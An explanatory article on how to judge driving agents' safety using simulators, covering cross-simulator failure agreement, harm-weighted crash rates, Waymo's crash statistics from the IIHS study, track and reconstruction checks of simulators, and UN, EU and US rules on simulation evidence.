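Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey to search for roads on which three lane-keeping systems fail. On average, only 47% of the failures they checked that were found in one simulator also occurred in the other two. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it happened in all five repetitions. On one 70-metre road, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

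When the search used two simulators together, 70% of the failures also occurred in the third. Some of this increase is automatic, because those failures had already happened in two simulators. The best pair depended on the system under test. Failures found with BeamNG and Donkey recurred 99% of the time for one lane-keeping system and only 25% for another.

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure invalid if it doesn't occur in every simulator. This rule helps developers find faults worth their time, but it is too strict for a safety evaluation, because the only simulator in which a failure occurs may also be the only one that models its cause.

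In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) found that two general simulators together predicted failures in a "digital twin" of a small physical car better than either did alone. A digital twin is a simulation built to match one particular vehicle, so this is still a comparison among simulations.

#### Moving whole agents

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, report one of the most successful transfers. They trained an agent in their own simulator, Gigaflow, and tested it without retraining in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo recordings. The agent beat the best previous results in all three. It had trained on altered versions of synthetic CARLA maps, so CARLA was not entirely new to it, but nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real streets.

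The agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in Gigaflow, but in nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes of under 100 metres each, or more than one every 7.5 kilometres. Most of those collisions were not its fault, and the scenes contain more interactions than ordinary driving, but the comparison still shows that a crash rate in one simulator is a poor guide to the rate in another.

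*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results in a different simulator, PufferDrive. The attempt did not reach the same performance, but the researchers also changed the training process, so the simulator may not be the reason.

The agent in *TerraZero* also transferred successfully from its own simulator to nuPlan, scoring 94.19 on Val14, compared with 93.8 for the Gigaflow agent. However, its training maps came from nuPlan, and the researchers adjusted its driving-style settings for each benchmark. They also trained agents on maps from different datasets and cities, then tested each agent on the maps used to train the others. The safety scores depended on the test maps but hardly on the training maps. This is encouraging evidence that varied training reduces dependence on particular maps, although each result comes from only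 about 100 scenes.

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) moved a driving policy from a simple simulation to a digital twin, and then to small model cars in a laboratory. Collisions increased as the setting became more realistic. The control software also changed after the first setting, so the increase can't be attributed to physics alone.

To test the cost limit, the evaluator should run the agent with and without the limit in a second simulator that has different physics, traffic and rendering. The gain carries over if the limit prevents a similar share of crashes there as in CARLA, even if the crash rates differ. A camera-based agent may need retraining before it can drive on the new images. If so, the test shows whether the training method works in both simulators, not whether a single trained agent does.

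### Inspecting the crash recordings

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision in nuPlan and Waymax. Of the 15 in nuPlan, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position, such as another road user appearing inside the ego vehicle. In four, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car. In the other two, another driver ran a red light.

In Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed 55.6% to simulated drivers behaving in ways the agent could not avoid, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 41.7% to vehicles or pedestrians that already overlapped at the start. They considered only the remaining five avoidable and the agent's fault.

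Inspection reduced the count from 187 to five, so the final count depends heavily on the judgement of the reviewers, who were also the agent's developers. It is better to write down the categories in advance and have someone classify the recordings without knowing which version of the agent was driving. The report should give the counts before and after exclusions.

Simulator faults can also make a mechanism look less effective than it is. In the invented example, suppose 24 crashes in each familiar cell came from vehicles overlapping at the start. Without those crashes, the cost limit reduces the count from 96 to 24, or by 75% instead of 60%. The reviewer should also watch some runs without recorded crashes, since a fault in collision detection can hide a crash.

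Some faults appear only when the evaluator compares runs. Tetteh and Fleming found that a MetaDrive simulator reused across episodes retains information from earlier ones, which can affect an agent's result. In their final tests, they started a new simulator for every episode. They also limit their MetaDrive conclusions to familiar conditions, because the training and test scenarios overlapped.

### When a local gain is still useful

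One objection to all this testing is that strange conditions are rare, so a mechanism that works only in familiar ones could still prevent most crashes. The invented example supports this. If 5% of encounters resemble the changed scenarios and 95% the familiar ones, the cost limit reduces the crash rate by

$$0.95 \times 3.6 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is 96% of the reduction in familiar scenarios. Few drivers ever meet a wall with a picture of a road on it, and a developer would be wrong to reject a useful mechanism because it fails there.

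The argument works if the familiar scenarios resemble most of the driving the agent will do. An agent for a fixed shuttle route, tested in an accurate model of that route, may meet this condition. The argument is much harder to defend for a CARLA agent on public roads. Real streets differ from CARLA in appearance, traffic and physics at once, so every real encounter is a changed scenario to some degree.

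A local gain is also stronger evidence when the evaluator understands its cause and the simulator models that cause well. Suppose the evaluator finds from the logs that the cost limit prevents crashes because the agent waits for larger gaps in oncoming traffic. Simulators can model this well because the time a car needs to pass a van depends mainly on distances and speeds, which even simple simulators calculate accurately. If the agent instead brakes sooner because it recognises CARLA's warning sign, the evaluator has no reason to expect the same gain where the sign looks different.

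Finally, a developer can use results from one simulator to discard ideas early. A mechanism that doesn't reduce crashes even in its training scenarios is unlikely to do so elsewhere, and testing it in one simulator takes far less work than testing it in three. But a test in familiar traffic would have missed the benefit of Distelzweig and colleagues' planner, so a promising idea deserves a second test with different traffic before the developer drops it.

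## Relating simulated crashes to risk on real roads

Suppose the cost limit still prevents crashes at the parked van in a second simulator with different traffic, and the developer wants to estimate how many crashes the limit would prevent on real roads. The developer can't get this number from the benchmark's crash rate, because benchmark designers fill short routes with dangerous encounters that are rare on ordinary trips.

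### How far apart the two rates are

Human crash rates show the scale of the difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in four US urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. This rate counts each driver involved in a crash separately, so it is comparable with the collision rate of one ego vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, supported the study.

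A million miles is about 1.61 million kilometres, so a human driver has one such crash per 396,000 kilometres. On a test route of 219 metres, that would be one crash in

$$\frac{396{,}000\ \text{km}}{0.219\ \text{km}} \approx 1.8\ \text{million runs}.$$

An agent that crashes in 1% of runs on this route has a crash rate about 18,000 times that of human drivers, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the agent is, because each run contains a staged hazard. The 1% is the chance of a crash once the hazard has appeared. The simulator also counts every scrape, while drivers report fewer than half of US crashes to the police, according to an estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite.

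A perfect benchmark result is just as hard to interpret. An agent that finishes 220 of these routes without a crash has driven 48 kilometres. The average human driver in the study drives about 8,000 times as far between police-reported crashes.

### Weighting by frequency and harm

To convert simulated results into road risk, the evaluator can extend the exposure-weighted sum for combining tasks, which multiplies how often a car meets each type of encounter ($e_k$) by the chance of a crash in it ($p_k$). Multiplying each term by the average harm such a crash does ($h_k$) gives the expected harm per 1,000 kilometres:

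$$H = \sum_k e_k\, p_k\, h_k.$$

This invented example has two types of scenario. In the harm rows, a pedestrian crash counts as ten times as bad as a cut-in crash.

| | Cut-ins | Pedestrians stepping out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per 1,000 km | 10 | 0.1 | |
| Crash probability, mechanism off | 1% | 40% | 20.5% (equal-weight average) |
| Crash probability, mechanism on | 2% | 20% | 11% (equal-weight average) |
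| Crashes per 1,000 km, off | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Crashes per 1,000 km, on | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Harm per 1,000 km, off | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Harm per 1,000 km, on | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The equal-weight average nearly halves, so a benchmark using it would show a large improvement. On the road, total harm would fall by 20%, but the number of crashes would rise by 57%, because cut-ins are a hundred times as common as pedestrians stepping out.

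Whether the mechanism is worth having depends on the harm weight. People will disagree about that weight, but the evaluator can calculate the point at which the mechanism starts to reduce harm. In this example, it reduces harm if a pedestrian crash counts more than five times as much as a cut-in crash. With a weight of ten, it reduces harm only if cut-ins are less than 200 times as common as pedestrians stepping out, so the benefit disappears if pedestrians step out half as often as the evaluator assumed.

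A fixed harm weight can also hide part of the effect. If the mechanism makes the car hit pedestrians more slowly, $h_k$ falls as well as $p_k$. The evaluator should therefore estimate harm separately for the two versions of the agent, using the recorded impact speeds.

#### Matching the frequency to the test

The frequency and the crash probability must describe the same kind of encounter. Most real cut-ins leave plenty of room, while benchmark designers stage tight ones. If the evaluator counts every lane change ahead of a car as a cut-in but measures crashes only in tight cut-ins, the formula will greatly overstate the risk.

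A comparison with human drivers can expose this mistake. In the example, 0.14 crashes per 1,000 kilometres is about 225 per million miles, or 55 times the human rate in the IIHS study. Either the agent drives very badly or the staged encounters are harder than the ones in the frequency count. Some scenarios have no usable frequency. Nobody knows how often a car meets a wall with a road painted on it, as in Fail2Drive, so that result can't be included in the sum.

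#### Using crash statistics instead of encounter counts

Crash records are easier to get than counts of encounters. A human crash rate of type $k$, written $\lambda_k$, already combines how often the encounter occurs with how often people crash in it. If the evaluator knows the human crash probability in the same simulated scenarios, the agent's expected crash rate is

$$\lambda^{\text{agent}} = \sum_k \lambda_k^{\text{human}}\, \frac{p_k^{\text{agent}}}{p_k^{\text{human}}}.$$

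According to Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had 0.13 head-on crashes per million miles. If people crash in 6% of simulated encounters with an oncoming car and the agent crashes in 3%, the agent's expected rate is half the human rate, or 0.065 per million miles. This method needs a human baseline for every scenario. It also leaves out crashes that human drivers rarely have, such as those caused by an agent braking hard for a shadow.

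The cost limit at the parked van can reduce the total number of crashes only slightly. In the same statistics, head-on crashes make up only 3% of the human total, so halving them would reduce all crashes by less than 2%, even if they all happened while passing a parked vehicle. Front-to-rear crashes are nearly ten times as common, at 1.27 per million miles. If the new agent brakes more abruptly and has 5% more of those, the total will stay about the same. Total harm might still fall, because the closing speed in a head-on crash is usually much higher.

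### What road data show about Waymo

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, has the best-documented driving agent on public roads. Teoh and colleagues compared its cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, counting only the Waymo miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat.

The two groups report crashes differently, which made them hard to compare. NHTSA's Standing General Order, a crash-reporting rule, required companies to report nearly any contact, however slight. The researchers reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed those on private property, those under manual control and those that weren't really crashes. They read the remaining descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of 736 crashes, and 64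 of these involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

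The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so chance can't explain it. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, compared with less than half for human drivers, but this can't explain the difference either. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of cities would have had about 192 crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, almost the same as the published reduction.

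Results for individual cities vary a lot more. In San Francisco, the interval is roughly 4% to 56% fewer crashes, assuming crashes are independent. Austin had only two crashes, too few to support a conclusion. A developer therefore shouldn't expect the overall 68% reduction to hold in a new city.

Some types of crash are also too rare to support a conclusion. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended the other vehicle twice, which is clearly below the human rate, by 91%. They had three crashes with cyclists, 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. They had no fatal crashes, but the human rate would produce only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, so an average driver would also have none about a third of the time.

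#### Limits of the comparison

The largest uncertainty is the judgement about which crashes someone would have reported. Of the 372 crashes in the sample involving Waymo's driverless cars, the researchers kept 64. They were confident that 25 of these would have been reported and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would give a rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 would give 7.4, well above the human rate, but would compare Waymo's slightest scrapes with only those human crashes reported to the police. Including every "maybe" was a cautious choice, and the result agrees with earlier studies that used other methods.

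The roads differed too. The human data cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only part of each. The San Francisco figures, for instance, include Oakland, where Waymo wasn't operating. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The researchers had no data on miles driven by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this difference.

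Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating that average shows that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in those areas. An attentive, sober driver would be a stricter standard.

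#### What the study can't establish about simulation

The IIHS study contains no simulated results, so it can't show whether any simulator predicts crashes correctly. Waymo's low crash rate was measured for a complete service, with its own sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of streets. It isn't evidence that a different agent that scores well in CARLA would be safe on real roads, and it doesn't show how much any single safety mechanism contributed.

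Road data also accumulate too slowly to judge each new version of an agent. The earlier sample-size formula, applied to miles instead of runs, shows that detecting a halving of Waymo's overall rate from 1.28 to 0.64 per million miles would take about 37 million miles with each version. Detecting a halving of the rate of head-on crashes, of which Waymo had three in 50 million miles, would take nearly 800 million. A developer who wants to know whether the cost limit helps at the parked van can't wait for that many miles, so has to rely on a simulator and check the simulator itself.

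### Checking a simulator against reality

Converting simulated crash rates to road risk assumes that an agent crashes about as often in a simulated encounter as it would in the same encounter on a road. Evaluators can test this assumption on a closed track, against road results, and with reconstructions of real crashes.

#### Matched runs on a track

In a matched test, a real car with the agent on board drives a staged scenario on a closed track, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and other vehicles. The evaluator records the starting positions, speeds and road surface, then sets up the same run in the simulator and compares the outcomes. Here is an invented result for 100 scenarios:

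| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in the simulator** | 12 | 8 |
| **Safe in the simulator** | 4 | 76 |

Simulation and track results agree in 88 scenarios, but even a simulator that never produced an unsafe event would agree in 84. The four scenarios in the bottom left matter more, because they are a quarter of the real failures and the simulator missed them. Since track time is expensive, testers may want to run only the 20 simulated failures on the track, but then they would never find these four.

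Simulated and real outcomes can also match because errors cancel out. A simulated car might detect the obstacle too late but have brakes that are too strong. The evaluator should compare when the car began to brake, how hard it braked and how close it came to the obstacle in simulation and on the track. The evaluator should also repeat each track run several times, because real runs vary. If the real stopping points are themselves 50 centimetres apart, a simulated stopping point 40 centimetres from one of them is a good match.

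Track tests give their strongest evidence about braking, steering, sensing and delay. They leave out much of what makes traffic dangerous, because a dummy on rails doesn't hesitate or wave the car through, and a hired driver who knows the script isn't surprised.

#### Comparing simulated and road results

An evaluator can also compare simulated crash rates with those on the road across several versions of an agent, cities or types of encounter. A high correlation shows that the simulator puts them in the right order, but it doesn't show that the size of a simulated improvement is right. Consider this invented case:

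| Version | Simulated crashes per 1,000 encounters | Road crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.2 |
| B | 4 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 |

The rank correlation between simulated and road crash rates is 1, but halving the simulated rate goes with a drop of only 8 or 9% on the road. The road improvement may be smaller because the simulator leaves out some encounters. A developer who had compared only the rankings would promise far too large an improvement, so the evaluator should also report how much the road rate changes with a given change in the simulated rate. The simulated figures should date from before the road results, since a simulator can easily be adjusted to fit crashes that have already happened.

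Comparing the mix of crash types in simulation and on real roads is an easier check, because it doesn't need several versions. In the IIHS study, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car in 13 of the 64 crashes, counting only two-vehicle crashes. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64, and the researchers judged it the primary or possible primary contributor in only 10. Traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model brakes for the vehicle ahead, so it would produce few of these rear collisions. A simulator with only this kind of traffic could leave out about a fifth of the crashes that this agent had on real roads.

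#### Reconstructing real crashes

A reconstruction starts with the evidence from an actual crash, such as police measurements, video and the data recorder in the car. The evaluator rebuilds the road and the vehicles' movements, then:

1. Plays the crash with the original movements, to check that the vehicles collide at the right place and speed.
2. Replaces one of the drivers with the agent and runs the scene again.
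3. Repeats this with different plausible values for anything uncertain, such as a speed between 45 and 55 kilometres per hour.
4. Reports how often the agent avoids the crash, and the impact speed when it doesn't.

The result depends strongly on when the agent takes over. If it takes over one second before impact at the human driver's speed, it may be unable to avoid the crash. If it starts ten seconds earlier, it may arrive more slowly and never meet the other car, which would count as a success even if it drove no more skilfully. Testing several starting moments would show how much of the benefit comes from careful approach and how much from quick reactions.

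Reconstructions have a built-in bias in favour of the agent, since every scene is one in which a human crashed. They can show which human crashes an agent would avoid, but they can't reveal new crashes that it would cause. Suppose an agent avoids 80% of human crashes but adds one new crash per million miles. Its total is then

$$4.06 \times 0.2 + 1.0 \approx 1.8$$

crashes per million miles, a reduction of 55% rather than 80%. To find the new crashes, the evaluator has to run the agent in ordinary traffic that didn't lead to a crash.

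### A model of a careful human driver

Reconstructions and staged tests both raise the question of what a good human driver would have done. To assess how well its own agent avoids crashes, Waymo (2026) uses a computer model called the Reference Driver (ReD), which it describes as a careful and competent human driver. An earlier Waymo model mainly predicted when an attentive driver would react. ReD also predicts how the driver would respond, including by braking, swerving or both.

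Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo explain how the model works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2026). At each step, the model estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. It then predicts many possible movements for that vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules until the other driver breaks one.

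The model compares these predictions with set goals, such as staying in the lane and not crashing. The worse the predicted outcome of the current plan, the faster a measure of "surprise" builds up. When this measure passes a threshold, the model searches for a new plan. It can consider only a limited number of plans, and moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The researchers compared the model with people in three situations. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

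- **A vehicle ahead brakes hard.** In 896 simulations, the model reacted later when it had been following at a greater distance, as people do.
- **An oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane.** The model ran 64 times at each of three angles, against 21 or 22 people per angle. At the steep and shallow angles, it usually escaped by steering, as people did. At the middle angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs.
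- **A vehicle turns into the lane at a red light without giving way.** The model ran 96 times in each of two versions, against 26 people per version. Median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of each other.

The third result is the most convincing, because the researchers hadn't used those data to tune the model. But a crash rate based on 26 people is only a rough estimate. If half of them crashed, the 95% interval would run from 32% to 68%, so a model could be quite inaccurate and still seem to match.

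The crash rate also depends heavily on the model's settings. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, crashes at the middle angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. When they removed its uncertainty about the other vehicle's movements, it didn't crash at all. An agent that crashed in 60% of these encounters would look safer than the unmodified model but less safe than the two modified versions. The researchers chose the unmodified model because it behaves most like people. That is a sound reason, but the choice of model has to come before anyone sees the agent's results.

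The model currently assumes that other vehicles don't react to it, so it doesn't cover an oncoming driver who makes room at the parked van. The researchers say it would need more visual cues to detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also doesn't represent fog, rain or glare, and its reaction times vary less than those of real people.

The model reacted much as people did in the second and third situations, but those people were in driving simulators. This agreement doesn't validate a simulator of the whole road either. It doesn't show that virtual cameras, tyres or traffic behave like real ones, or that a driving agent would crash as often on a street as in CARLA.

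### What regulators require of simulation evidence

#### United Nations

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that separate votes added identical sets of rules to two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 185.

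Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). They must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An approval authority or designated assessor then reviews the safety case, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained before the vote.

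The rules set no minimum accuracy for simulations, according to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. The company explains that accuracy depends on how each user sets up the software, and that the industry is still working on common measures. This is plausible, although rFpro sells simulation software and so has an interest in the subject. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is good enough for each use, and two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

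GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would make part of that argument explicit. It describes a new paragraph, dated 10 June 2026, that would require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and where its limits are. For the cost limit, such a document should state whether anyone has compared the simulated oncoming drivers with real ones.

Sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. A UN official told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Herald, that they should enter into force in January 2027. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. The official's date is safer for planning. Details are still being worked out, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a meeting of the follow-up working group in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 to discuss safety cases and approvals.

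#### European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from simulation tools. Authorities can therefore accept simulated evidence, but they have to examine how the manufacturer produced it.

A separate UN regulation, also available on EUR-Lex, covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible for the car. It has one annex on judging the credibility of virtual toolchains and another on physical tests, so developers of these systems also have to address whether their simulations are credible.

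#### United States

The United States voted for the global rules, but the UN's credibility criteria for simulation won't bind companies there unless the country adopts them into its own law. In a January 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft. According to the notice, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text.

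The federal Standing General Order covers crashes that have already happened, so it can't replace checking simulation evidence before deployment. It doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds on 16 June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new thresholds rather than safer driving.
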